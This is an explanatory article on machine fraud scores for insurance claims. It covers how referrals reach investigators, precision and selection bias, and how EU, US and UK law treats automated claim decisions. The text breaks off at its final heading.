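# Explained fraud referrals in insurance claims: machine scores, human investigators and the evidence

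## How a suspicious claim reaches an investigator

Insurance fraud is deception meant to get a payment that the insurer does not owe. A policyholder may report an accident that never happened, damage a car on purpose, or add an old dent to a genuine repair bill. Insurers receive far more claims than they can examine closely, so they pay most after light checks and send a small number to the special investigation unit (SIU), a team of specialists who gather evidence on suspected fraud. Sending a claim to the SIU is called a referral.

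Insurers traditionally used staff judgement and lists of warning signs to pick out suspicious claims. Many now also use a model to compute a fraud score, which rates how suspicious a claim is, and some show their staff which factors raised the score. The score only ranks claims. Deciding whether a claim is fraudulent still requires evidence, and a person makes that decision where the tool serves as decision support.

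### One motor claim from submission to outcome

*The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims* (van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues, 2023) describes how a suspicious claim reaches an investigator in Dutch non-life insurance, which covers cars, homes and liability. Hogeschool Utrecht, a university of applied sciences, worked on the project with Copenhagen Business School and the Dutch Association of Insurers. Between February and June 2023 the team reviewed the literature and interviewed five people in four organisations for about an hour each: a manager of a centre against financial crime, a chief analytics officer, a head of anti-fraud, an ethicist and an actuary. All five worked at managerial level, as the researchers acknowledge, so claim handlers and investigators might describe the process differently.

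Suppose a driver reports that someone hit her parked car, and sends in a garage's invoice. Her insurer's claims system first checks shared databases to see whether she has claimed for the same damage elsewhere or has a history of insurance fraud. Some insurers then use software to route the claim to either immediate payment or manual handling. The software may use hand-written rules alone or combine them with a machine-learning model. If nothing looks odd, the insurer pays the driver without any employee reading the claim.

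Otherwise the claim goes to a claim handler (an adjuster, in the United States), who sees the risks that the system has flagged. The handler may ask the driver questions or request more documents, and then either settles the claim or refers it to an investigator. Handlers can also refer claims with low scores. The investigator first checks whether the indicators justify opening a case. If they do, the investigation may involve questioning the policyholder and exchanging information with investigators at other insurers. The process diagram in the Dutch study therefore shows two insurers, joined by central databases and a network of investigators.

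Investigators decide independently whether the claim is fraudulent, and they need what van den Berg and colleagues call legal evidence to support or dismiss the suspicion. The study does not define the standard of proof. A fraud score could hardly meet one, because it measures how closely a claim resembles other claims, and the resemblance may have an innocent cause. The investigator needs a fact about this claim, such as the garage's statement that it never issued the invoice or a photograph that predates the accident. The insurer can then refuse the claim and report the case to a warning system that other insurers consult, so a mistaken finding can affect how other insurers treat the driver as well as leave the repair unpaid.

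Van den Berg and colleagues quote the head of anti-fraud as saying, "We call it a fraud risk model because the model itself doesn't detect fraud." In that account, the handler and the investigator each assess the claim before anyone calls it fraud. The name is partly about training, because staff who think of the tool as a fraud detector may treat a high score as proof of fraud.

### What different frauds leave behind

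An exaggerated claim starts from a real loss. For example, a car did hit a bollard, but the repair invoice includes a door that was already scratched. Most of the file is therefore true, and the signs of exaggeration are in the amounts and documents, such as a price too high for the damage or an altered photograph. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports that one in three surveyed consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document. However, Verisk sells services to insurers, and people who would consider altering an image or document may never submit one.

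In an invented claim, the event never happened or the policyholder staged it. An investigator looks for gaps and contradictions in the story, such as a late report, no police attendance, or a policy that began shortly before the accident, though all of these also occur in honest claims. Fabricated pictures can fill some of the gaps. Insurance Business' *Warning over new AI insurance scams* describes a demonstration in which a fraud specialist used generative AI to produce believable crash scenes almost instantly.

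Organised fraud rings may file claims that look ordinary on their own. The signs of fraud are the same people, garages, bank accounts or email addresses recurring under different policyholders' names, which a handler who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice.

The insurance industry also distinguishes "soft" fraud, which is opportunistic, from "hard" fraud, which is premeditated. Exaggerated claims usually count as soft, while staged accidents and fraud rings count as hard.

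### Four ways of flagging a claim

Red-flag rules are conditions that experienced staff write down. A rule might flag any theft reported within a month of the policy's start. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, describe a fraud detection cycle in which the rules flag claims, experts investigate them, and the insurer revises the rules based on what the experts found. Anyone can see why a rule flagged a claim by reading which condition the claim met. But rules need upkeep, because fraudsters change their methods and a rule written for last year's scheme keeps flagging claims until somebody removes it.

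A supervised model replaces the expert's conditions with patterns estimated from past cases. Investigators' verdicts label those cases as fraud (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and the model estimates P(Y = 1 | x) = f(x), the probability of fraud given the claim's features x. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) models a Belgian insurer's motor claims with features that include the claimed amount, the number of days before the policyholder reported the incident, and the number of claims in the previous five years. The function f may be a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability, or a less transparent model such as a neural network. Either way, the model depends on which claims investigators examined in the past, which is a source of selection bias, and it may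 miss a scheme that no investigator has uncovered.

Anomaly detection measures how far a claim departs from typical claims, so it doesn't need past claims labeled as fraudulent or honest. PRIDIT, a prominent early technique, turns each categorical answer on a claim into a number for how abnormal that answer is. It then combines the numbers into one suspicion score using principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many variables into a few. Anomaly detection can flag a new kind of fraud, but it can just as well flag an honest claim from someone who owns a rare car or had a strange accident.

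Network analysis looks for the links that fraud rings leave. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues built a network of a few million claims and parties, linking each claim to its policyholders, brokers, garages and loss experts. Fraudulent claims in these data tended to connect to other fraudulent claims. The researchers then ranked claims with an algorithm related to the one behind early web search, adjusted so that a claim scores higher the closer and more densely it connects to known fraud. Models that used these network features outperformed models that used only the claim's own details, and using both kinds of information improved detection further. Campo and Antonio give a toy example with seven claims, in which one party appears on all three fraudulent claims and connects through them to two other fraudsters. An obvious risk of the method is that an honest customer's claim can score higher because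 the customer used a crooked garage.

Insurers often mix these methods. The chief analytics officer in the Dutch study said the firm combined a machine-learning algorithm with business rules because this worked best.

### Counting hits and misses

Four measures recur in discussions of such tools, and an example with invented numbers shows how they relate. An insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and refers 200 to its special investigations unit (SIU).

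| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not referred | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is 1%. Precision is the share of referred claims that prove fraudulent, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of all fraudulent claims that the insurer refers, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The 140 honest claims referred to the SIU are false referrals.

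Accuracy is useless at such a base rate, because an insurer that referred nothing would treat 99% of these claims correctly and catch no fraud. A lower base rate also reduces precision, even when the tool stays the same. If only 50 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, and the tool still flagged 60% of the fraudulent claims and 1.4% of the honest ones, it would produce 30 correct referrals and about 140 false ones, and precision would fall to roughly 18%.

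Real insurers can fill in only the top row of the table. In the Belgian data, formal investigations covered less than 1% of claims each year, and fewer than half of them ended in a fraud label, so precision for the whole selection process was below one half. Recall and the true base rate are unknown because nobody investigated the rest of the claims.

### Estimates of total losses

Any estimate of the total cost of insurance fraud has to include fraud that no one caught, and that part rests on assumption. Claims Journal (2012) reported an estimate by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an American anti-fraud alliance, of more than $80 billion a year in the United States, with property and casualty insurance likely accounting for over $30 billion. Campo and Antonio cite an FBI figure of more than $40 billion a year for non-life insurance, or $400 to $700 in extra premiums for an average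 family. SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, says that about one in ten property and casualty losses involves fraud, according to Insurance Business. None of these publications explains how its figure was calculated.

Confirmed fraud is far smaller. In Belgium, it is fewer than half of under 1% of claims, or less than one claim in 200. The SAS figure measures losses and the Belgian one measures claims, so they are not strictly comparable. They could both be right if most fraud goes undetected, but neither source offers a way to check whether it does. Estimated detection rates can't be checked either, because nobody has observed the total amount of fraud. Industry Today's *AI and the Fight Against Property and Casualty Fraud* gives rates of 20% to 40% for soft fraud and 40% to 80% for hard fraud.

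Figures for what insurers save by detecting fraud are more reliable than estimates of total fraud, but they give little indication of that total. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues cite Dutch Association of Insurers figures showing savings of €79 million in 2015 and €82 million in 2018.

### How many insurers use these tools

The best adoption figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate. It has used the states' powers of examination to survey insurers one line of business at a time. In a survey of 193 car insurers that began in 2021, 49% used AI for fraud detection. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 42% of 194 home insurers did so, and that 26 companies used AI to detect organised crime rings. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole,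 Fier and Marzen, 2026) gives higher shares, 58% for car insurers and 55% for home insurers, because it also counts insurers that were planning or exploring such use. Both NAIC surveys covered only larger insurers and left out generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, so they miss some of the simpler fraud scores.

The figures for health insurance are harder to interpret. Cole and colleagues put use, plans and exploration together at 65% of 93 insurers. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) lists fraud detection at 70% "in production", but does not make clear what the percentage is of. That figure should be the lower of the two, because it excludes plans and exploration. This survey also included generalized linear models, so comparing its results with those for car and home insurance would mislead in any case.

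Industry surveys give higher figures. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's *The State of Insurance Fraud Technology* (2021), produced with SAS, drew on answers from 80 members, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Latest Insurance Fraud Technology and Trends Identified in 2022 Report* (2022). Claims Journal (2022) reported that 96% of respondents used some fraud-detection technology, 88% used automatic red flags, and 80% used predictive analytics, up from 55% in 2018. Companies that join an anti-fraud alliance are probably keener on such tools than the average insurer. The percentages also cover only which technologies are in use and don't show who makes the decision.

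The NAIC asked insurers, in its *AI/ML Field Formatting Instructions*, to classify each model as automation (the model executes without human intervention), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a person decides) or support (the model provides information without suggesting a decision). Gaffney reports that most home insurers' models for referring claims fell under augmentation, and that the other fraud models were a mix of augmentation and support. This is consistent with the car survey.

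Insurers can use the same screening technology to refer suspicious claims to a person and to settle ordinary claims with no person involved. The health survey separated these two uses. For individual plans, Humphreys counts 38 companies under detecting and referring potentially fraudulent claims and 29 under automatic decisions on claims that the system classifies as non-fraudulent. Cole and colleagues also describe insurers using AI to identify low-risk claims for fast handling.

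## Which decisions a person must take

An insurer that screens claims with a fraud score makes several decisions about each claim, and it can automate some and leave others to staff. Depending on the decision, a mistake may cost the insurer a few hundred euros or affect an honest customer for years.

| Decision | Typical mistake | Who bears it | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay automatically | A fraudulent claim gets paid | The insurer, and other customers through premiums | Partly: it can demand the money back, but has to prove the fraud |
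| Hold | An honest claimant waits | The claimant | It can pay later, but can't give back weeks without a car |
| Refer to the SIU | An honest claimant faces an investigation | The claimant, and the investigator who loses time | Mostly, if the SIU closes the case quickly |
| Refuse | An honest claimant goes unpaid | The claimant | Yes, but usually only if the claimant contests it |
| Report to a shared register | Other insurers see an honest person as a fraudster | The claimant | It can withdraw the entry, but not what other insurers have already done because of it |

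Holding a claim is easy to overlook as a decision because nobody announces it. Software that takes a claim out of the instant-payment queue has held it, even if no employee suspects fraud yet. If the hold has no time limit, a claimant who needs the money may accept a low offer or give up, and the hold then has the effect of a refusal.

When an insurer enters someone in a register, it shares its finding with firms that haven't seen the evidence. According to van den Berg and colleagues, the Dutch insurers' warning system runs under a protocol that the Dutch Data Protection Authority approved. If an insurer reported people to such a register based on machine scores alone, other firms would receive suspicions that nobody had checked.

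Each of these decisions can be partly or fully automated. For referrals, software can display a score, recommend a referral, refer the claim unless a handler objects, or refer it without asking anyone. Referral by default is awkward because the handler is formally in charge, but the claim is referred if she does nothing. An insurer might reasonably automate small payments fully, let software recommend referrals, and keep it out of refusals altogether.

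### Why automatic payment and automatic refusal differ

A model can be accurate enough to pay claims automatically without being accurate enough to refuse them. The invented insurer in the previous section left 9,800 claims unreferred, of which 40 were fraudulent, so paying them all automatically would be a mistake in 0.4% of cases. With the same model and threshold, it referred 200 claims, of which 140 were honest, so refusing them all automatically would be a mistake in 70% of cases. Refusals are often wrong even when the model is fairly good, because almost all claims are honest. For the same reason, payments are usually right even when the model is mediocre. If precision rose to 90%, one in ten refused claimants would still be honest.

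An insurer can pay a claim because it has found no reason not to, but it generally needs proof to refuse one for fraud, and a score can't supply that. The insurer can also correct mistaken payments by checking a sample of paid claims and adjusting its threshold, whereas an honest claimant has to find out that a refusal was wrong and then spend time fighting it, which some people won't do. Automated fraud findings in public benefits have gone badly wrong in this way.

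Fraudsters can exploit automatic payment by submitting small claims to learn which ones are paid without review. Insurers can limit the damage by capping automatic payments and sending a random sample of low-scoring claims to a handler. If software pays less than the claimant asked for, it has refused part of the claim, so the arguments about refusal apply to that part.

### When a score counts as a decision

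Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the company or the authorising law must provide safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's view and to contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to health data, which many injury claims contain.

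Under the regulation's preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring. An insurer relying on this would still need a law that permits the decision and protects the claimant, so the preamble doesn't create a general exemption for fraud detection.

An automatic refusal easily falls under Article 22, since it denies someone a payment under a contract. An insurer could argue that the refusal was necessary to perform that contract, but the argument is weak when other insurers have people decide the same kind of claim. Automatic payment in full is also a solely automated decision, but the contract exception suits it better, and the claimant has nothing to contest.

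A referral is a harder case because the software passes the claim to a person. The most relevant ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

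The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't have the information needed to explain the score.

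An insurer that buys scores from an outside firm is in much the same position as the bank. The gap is smaller where the insurer runs its own model, because one company holds the information and is responsible for the refusal. How strongly its staff rely on the score is still an open question.

### A referral that investigators nearly always accept

Suppose investigators at the invented insurer open a case on 196 of the 200 referred claims and find fraud in 60. They have accepted 98% of referrals, so the score in practice determines who gets investigated. But investigators clear most of the people they look into, so the score doesn't determine whose claims are refused. Those refusals are human decisions, provided the investigators relied on evidence they had gathered.

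Whether the decision to investigate falls under Article 22 then depends on how the investigation affects the claimant. A two-day check of an invoice probably doesn't affect anyone significantly. An investigation that keeps a self-employed driver without a van for three months plausibly does. If investigators opened each such case without reading it, the insurer would struggle to argue that the 98% were human decisions.

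If investigators instead refuse 196 of the 200 claims, the case looks much more like SCHUFA, but the high rate doesn't show that they are simply following the tool. A tool that refers only claims with duplicate invoices might be right 98% of the time, and careful investigators would then refuse 98% of the claims. Investigators who accept referrals without checking them could produce the same rate.

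Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require human involvement in a decision to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. For a fraud claim, a useful test is whether the evidence in the file would support refusal if a handler's tip, rather than a score, had sent the claim to the SIU. If it would, the score only selected the claim for attention, but if the file contains nothing except the score and its reasons, the refusal was in effect automated.

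This is an inference from the SCHUFA judgment, a credit case about lenders that relied heavily on a score, whereas an investigator's job is to gather further evidence. The comparison is therefore strongest for insurers whose investigators have little time per case or must justify every referral they close.

### The AI Act and European supervisors

Under the GDPR, much depends on whether a person made the decision. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and puts the heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not fraud scoring of car, home or liability claims.

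The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, also puts claims management in health insurance outside the category, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing risk or setting a price. These examples may change. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

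In one of its examples, the European Commission considers a system that flags applications for public benefits for possible fraud, after which a human case handler assesses each flagged application. The Commission classes this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A flag on an insurance claim can have the same effects, but the Act lists eligibility for essential public benefits and does not list private insurance claims. Having a person decide doesn't change the result in either case. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human intervention does not by itself take a listed use out of scope.

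An insurer's system can still be high-risk if it combines functions. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, another law firm's analysis, explains that the draft guidelines exempt credit-scoring systems whose main purpose is fraud detection but have no matching exemption for life and health insurance. A health insurer that used one system to set premiums and flag fraud would therefore have a high-risk system, unless the fraud function was really a separate system with its own purpose.

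For systems outside the high-risk list, the main guidance is the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors. The opinion explains to supervisors how to interpret existing insurance law when an insurer uses AI, and adds no new requirements. EIOPA expects stricter controls for systems that could do more harm. Relevant factors include how autonomously the system acts, how many customers it affects, and whether the insurance is compulsory by law, as motor liability insurance is. Insurers should define who is responsible for what, train the staff who oversee the system, keep records and give customers a way to complain.

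EIOPA accepts that insurers cannot fully explain some systems, such as those that process images, and allows them to compensate with measures such as more human oversight. More oversight only helps if a person can spot mistakes in a score that nobody can fully explain, and it is far from clear that people can. The opinion also cites Commission guidance under which some established methods, such as logistic regression, may not count as AI. Insurance law still requires adequate controls over those models, as it does for mathematical models generally.

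### The United States

American insurance rules come mostly from the states. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, but it takes effect only in states that issue it. Under the bulletin, existing laws against unfair claims practices also cover decisions that AI makes or supports, and insurers should have a written programme for governing AI systems. The controls should match the risk to consumers, which is judged partly by how much people are involved in the final decision, but the bulletin does not reserve any claim decision for a person.

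PYMNTS reports that 12 states are piloting an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which covers claims, underwriting and fraud detection. The tool helps regulators question insurers about what they do in practice, but it doesn't give claimants a right to a human decision.

State fraud laws also impose reporting duties. California requires insurers to maintain an SIU and to notify the state's Fraud Division within 60 days of determining that a claim appears fraudulent. New York allows 30 days. Both reporting duties depend on the insurer reaching a view about the claim, and a high score alone hardly amounts to one. A careless report could start a criminal inquiry, and the claimant may have little recourse because states commonly protect insurers that report in good faith from lawsuits.

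Several states require human review of some health insurance denials. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to individually review denials based on medical necessity. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making these adverse decisions, even in part, but expressly permits their use for fraud detection. Because these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, they don't help a driver whose insurer suspects her of staging a collision.

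### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A company may now take most significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. An automatic refusal of a car claim is therefore easier to justify under British data protection law than under the EU's GDPR.

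The question about rubber-stamped referrals remains, because the Act treats a decision as solely automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Separately, Financial Conduct Authority rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer with only a score to show would find it difficult to meet these requirements.

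### What to tell the investigator and what to tell the claimant

An investigator needs leads, such as the number of an earlier claim that used the same bank account, while the claimant needs to know enough to correct a mistake or contest a refusal. EIOPA says that explanations should suit their recipients. It says that supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, and that customers who ask should be told in simple language how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

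European law gives claimants the strongest right to an explanation when the decision was solely automated. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whose mobile operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit firm sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the check had treated her as not creditworthy. The firm refused to say more, citing trade secrecy.

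The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. A complicated formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with this.

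If an investigator really decides the claim, this right to an explanation of the automated logic may not apply. The claimant still has a right of access to their personal data, which could well include the score, unless national law restricts that right. In the Netherlands, the insurers' association also has a binding ethical framework for its members. Van den Berg and colleagues report that it entitles customers to human intervention and an explanation when an insurer uses a data-driven system, and the wording they give does not limit this to fully automated decisions.

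### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

Insurers worry that detailed explanations will teach people how to avoid detection. Telling a loan applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested for credit, does little harm. But if a fraudster is told that a claim below €2,000, reported within a week, would have passed, he can shape his next claim to fit.

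Disclosing details during an investigation could also undermine it, because a claimant who learns which document raised suspicion could replace it or agree a story with the garage. Van den Berg and colleagues interviewed the manager of a centre against financial crime, who said that investigators need to withhold details to protect their fact-finding, but accepted that an insurer must explain why a claim is taking longer. Some staff also objected to disclosure because they had spent time and money on models that they didn't want to hand to competitors.

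The law allows some secrecy. Article 23 of the GDPR lets national laws restrict access where this is necessary and proportionate for purposes that include investigating crime. British law has a similar exemption, which applies only so far as disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Neither justifies keeping everything secret indefinitely just because fraud is suspected.

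The best reply to insurers is that they can tell a claimant the evidence without revealing how the model works. During the investigation, the insurer can say that it is checking the repair invoice. If it then refuses the claim, it can say that the garage denies issuing that invoice. An honest driver can respond with her bank statement or the mechanic's messages without knowing the model's weights or thresholds. Insurers also have much less need to keep the evidence secret once the investigation has ended.

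Some indicators remain mostly useful even if fraudsters know about them. A fraud ring that wants to avoid shared bank accounts and garages has to find new ones, which is harder than reporting a claim sooner or asking for a smaller amount. Insurers therefore have good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but much less reason to hide the general kinds of information they check. It is uncertain how much fraud would result from disclosure, because van den Berg and colleagues report the risk from earlier literature and interviews and did not measure it.

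## Scoring claims and choosing how many to refer

A supervised model's scores depend on which past claims the insurer recorded as fraudulent. After the model ranks new claims, the insurer still has to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to refer.

### What counts as a fraud label

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes in detail how investigations become training labels. It uses claims made by individuals between 2020 and 2025 at Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, which settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation. When Fremtind's specialists investigate, they may dismiss the suspicion, remain suspicious but lack the evidence for a police report, or find enough evidence to file one.

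Some cases also raise suspicion of money laundering. For example, someone might insure a stolen car and then claim for damage to it, so that the payout looks like legitimate money. If an internal investigation doesn't dispel the suspicion, Fremtind sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. The dataset contains 148 such laundering cases, 1,582 fraud cases and 1,800 cases where suspicion remained but evidence was lacking. About 2.5 million other claims count as legitimate because nobody investigated them.

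None of these labels is a court verdict. Goldar and colleagues searched public court records and found no prosecution for laundering in any of the 148 cases. In one case, a man claimed about $2,000 for a damaged television and sent an order confirmation that looked manipulated. The shop confirmed that the purchase was genuine, but the buyer was a company linked to him. He couldn't document that the television had become his, so Fremtind refused the claim and reported him. His case has the same label as one involving a sports car whose electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad.

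The definition of fraud differs in other insurers' data. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, studied theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. Claim handlers had referred 857 files to its SIU, which found no fraud in 184. The researchers counted the other 673 as fraudulent, although some were only suspected.

| Insurer | Labelled as fraud | Labelled as not fraud |
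|---|---|---|
| Belgian | Investigators found fraud | Investigators cleared the claim, or nobody investigated it |
| Norwegian (best model) | Suspicion remained after an investigation, with or without enough evidence for the police | Nobody investigated the claim |
| Large European | Investigators established or suspected fraud | Investigators cleared the claim, or it came from a sample of unsuspected claims and showed no signs of fraud |

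An insurer that counts suspicion as fraud will report higher precision than one that requires proof, even if their investigators do the same work. Labelling habits can also change over time. Fremtind's staff used the code for cases without enough evidence more often in later years, so a model could mistake anything else that changed in those years for a sign of fraud. Goldar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

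### Claim features and network features

A model that scores new claims can use only what the insurer knows at the time of scoring. Goldar and colleagues chose 66 features available immediately after a customer registers a claim, including the customer's insurance products, premium payments, earlier claims, income and age. They excluded anything an investigation produced. For instance, a note that an investigator had phoned the garage would predict the fraud label very well in old data but wouldn't exist for a new claim.

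Their model uses gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Features describing insurance products, claims history, the current claim and premium payments accounted for 85% of the features' total contribution to the model's fit. That figure describes the model as a whole, so explaining one claim's score requires a different method, such as Shapley values.

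The Belgian network study added information about who else was involved in a claim. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues gave every claim and every party a score by repeating two calculations until the numbers settled:

c = αSp + (1 − α)c⁰

p = Sᵀc

Here c contains the claims' scores and p the scores of the parties, such as policyholders and garages. The vector c⁰ marks the claims that investigators had already found fraudulent. The matrix S records which parties appear on which claims and scales down the links of parties with many claims, so a garage with 500 claims adds little to the score of each. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the network relative to the known frauds.

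A claim marked in c⁰ gets a high score by design, so testing the method on the same claims would make it look better than it is. The researchers therefore marked known frauds from the first five years of data, then trained and tested their models on claims from the sixth. They turned the scores into features, such as the highest score among a claim's parties. A separate set of neighbourhood features included the number of parties to the claim and the share of their other claims that investigators had found fraudulent.

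| Features in the model | AUROC for fraud | Known fraud among the top-scoring 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and policyholder details | 0.662 | 21% |
| Network scores | 0.660 | 28% |
| Neighbourhood features | 0.719 | 33% |
| All of these | 0.792 | 38% |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent claim above a randomly chosen other claim, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of known fraud in the test data that the insurer would find by examining the highest-scoring tenth of claims. A random tenth would contain 10% of it on average.

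### Measuring a model when fraud is rare

Accuracy is not a useful measure at Fremtind, because a model that labelled every claim legitimate would be right about laundering more than 99.99% of the time. AUROC avoids that problem but can still make a model look more useful than it is. The Belgian model with all features had an AUROC of 0.792, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was only 0.081. Random ranking would give about 0.018, the share of fraud in the dataset. That share is higher than in practice because the researchers combined every investigated claim from the year with a sample of only about 20,000 others.

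Goldar and colleagues introduced the Budget-Weighted Capture Rate (BWCR) to measure how many laundering cases a model finds when staff can review only a few claims:

BWCR = 0.25 × Recall@2% + 0.50 × Recall@4% + 0.25 × Recall@6%

Recall@2% is the share of all laundering cases found among the highest-scoring 2% of claims. Fremtind would not disclose its exact capacity but considered 2–6% realistic. Random ranking would give a BWCR of 4%.

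The researchers tested three ways of using the labels. A model trained only on laundering cases reached 53.2%, one trained to distinguish laundering, fraud and unproven suspicion reached 57.8%, and one that treated all three as a single group reached 64.8%. The extra labels probably helped because laundering cases resemble other frauds in some ways and there were so few laundering cases to learn from. In the last of four test periods, when the most laundering cases were available for training, the single-group model beat the laundering-only model by only about one percentage point. Each test period contained 29 laundering cases, so differences of a few points could come from one or two claims.

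The BWCR also doesn't measure how many honest claims staff would have to review. The last test period contained about 172,000 claims, so the top-scoring 4% would be nearly 6,900. If those included two-thirds of the period's laundering cases, staff would find about 19, or roughly one for every 350 claims reviewed. They would also find other fraud, but investigators had identified only 893 suspicious claims of any kind in that period. Even if all 893 ranked in the top 4%, precision would be about 13%.

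Fremtind formally investigates about one claim in a thousand, so a review of 2–6% of claims would presumably be a quick check before any referral. The model seems useful for this check. Goldar and colleagues report that it outperformed the insurer's existing rules for newly registered claims, although Fremtind did not disclose by how much.

### How selection bias arises

A capture rate of 65% means 65% of the laundering that Fremtind's staff had already found, which may be only part of the total.

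An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a model. An insurer receives 10,000 theft claims and 10,000 windscreen claims, and 2% of each are fraudulent. Its handlers distrust theft claims, so they refer 1,000 of them but only 50 windscreen claims, choosing at random within each type. Investigators find 20 frauds among the theft claims and one among the windscreen claims.

The insurer records all the remaining claims as honest and trains a model on all 20,000. In these records fraud is 20 times as common among theft claims, so the model gives them higher scores, and the next year handlers refer even fewer windscreen claims. Nearly all the fraud investigators then find is in theft claims, which appears to confirm the model. Testing the model on claims held back from training would not reveal the mistake, because their labels also depend on which claims handlers referred.

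In this example the insurer could avoid the problem by training only on investigated claims, where the fraud rate is 2% for both types. That works because the handlers chose which claims to investigate at random. Real handlers refer the claims that look most suspicious, so investigated claims differ from the rest even within the same type.

Medicine has a similar problem, known as verification bias. If doctors confirm a disease only in patients they selected for a definitive test, estimates of another method's accuracy in detecting it can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, traces the problem to research from 1983.

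The Belgian data show that the features of claims an insurer investigates can differ from those of known fraud. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues trained one model to predict which claims the insurer had investigated and another to predict which it had labelled as fraud. In the models that used only claim and policyholder details, police attendance at the accident roughly quadrupled the odds of an investigation but did not significantly predict a fraud label. Policyholders who had been at fault more often in the past five years were less likely to be investigated but more likely to have a fraud label. The researchers caution that correlated features make individual effects hard to interpret. The second model is also subject to selection bias, because only investigated claims can have a fraud label.

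Dionne and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the fraud that insurers miss. They drew about 1,000 claims at random from those the insurer had not suspected and found some indication of fraud in 55. An indication isn't proof, but if one in five of those 55 claims was fraudulent, about 1% of unsuspected claims would be fraudulent, or roughly 5,000 at an insurer that received about 500,000 claims.

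Statistical corrections for selection bias need assumptions that fraud referrals often violate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a theoretical paper not about insurance, obtains precise estimates if the recorded data account for which cases were selected and every kind of case had some chance of selection. A handler may refer a claim because the caller hesitated on the phone, a reason the database doesn't record. If an insurer investigates only the highest-scoring claims, most claims have no chance of selection.

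### Why investigating only the top scores can stop a model learning

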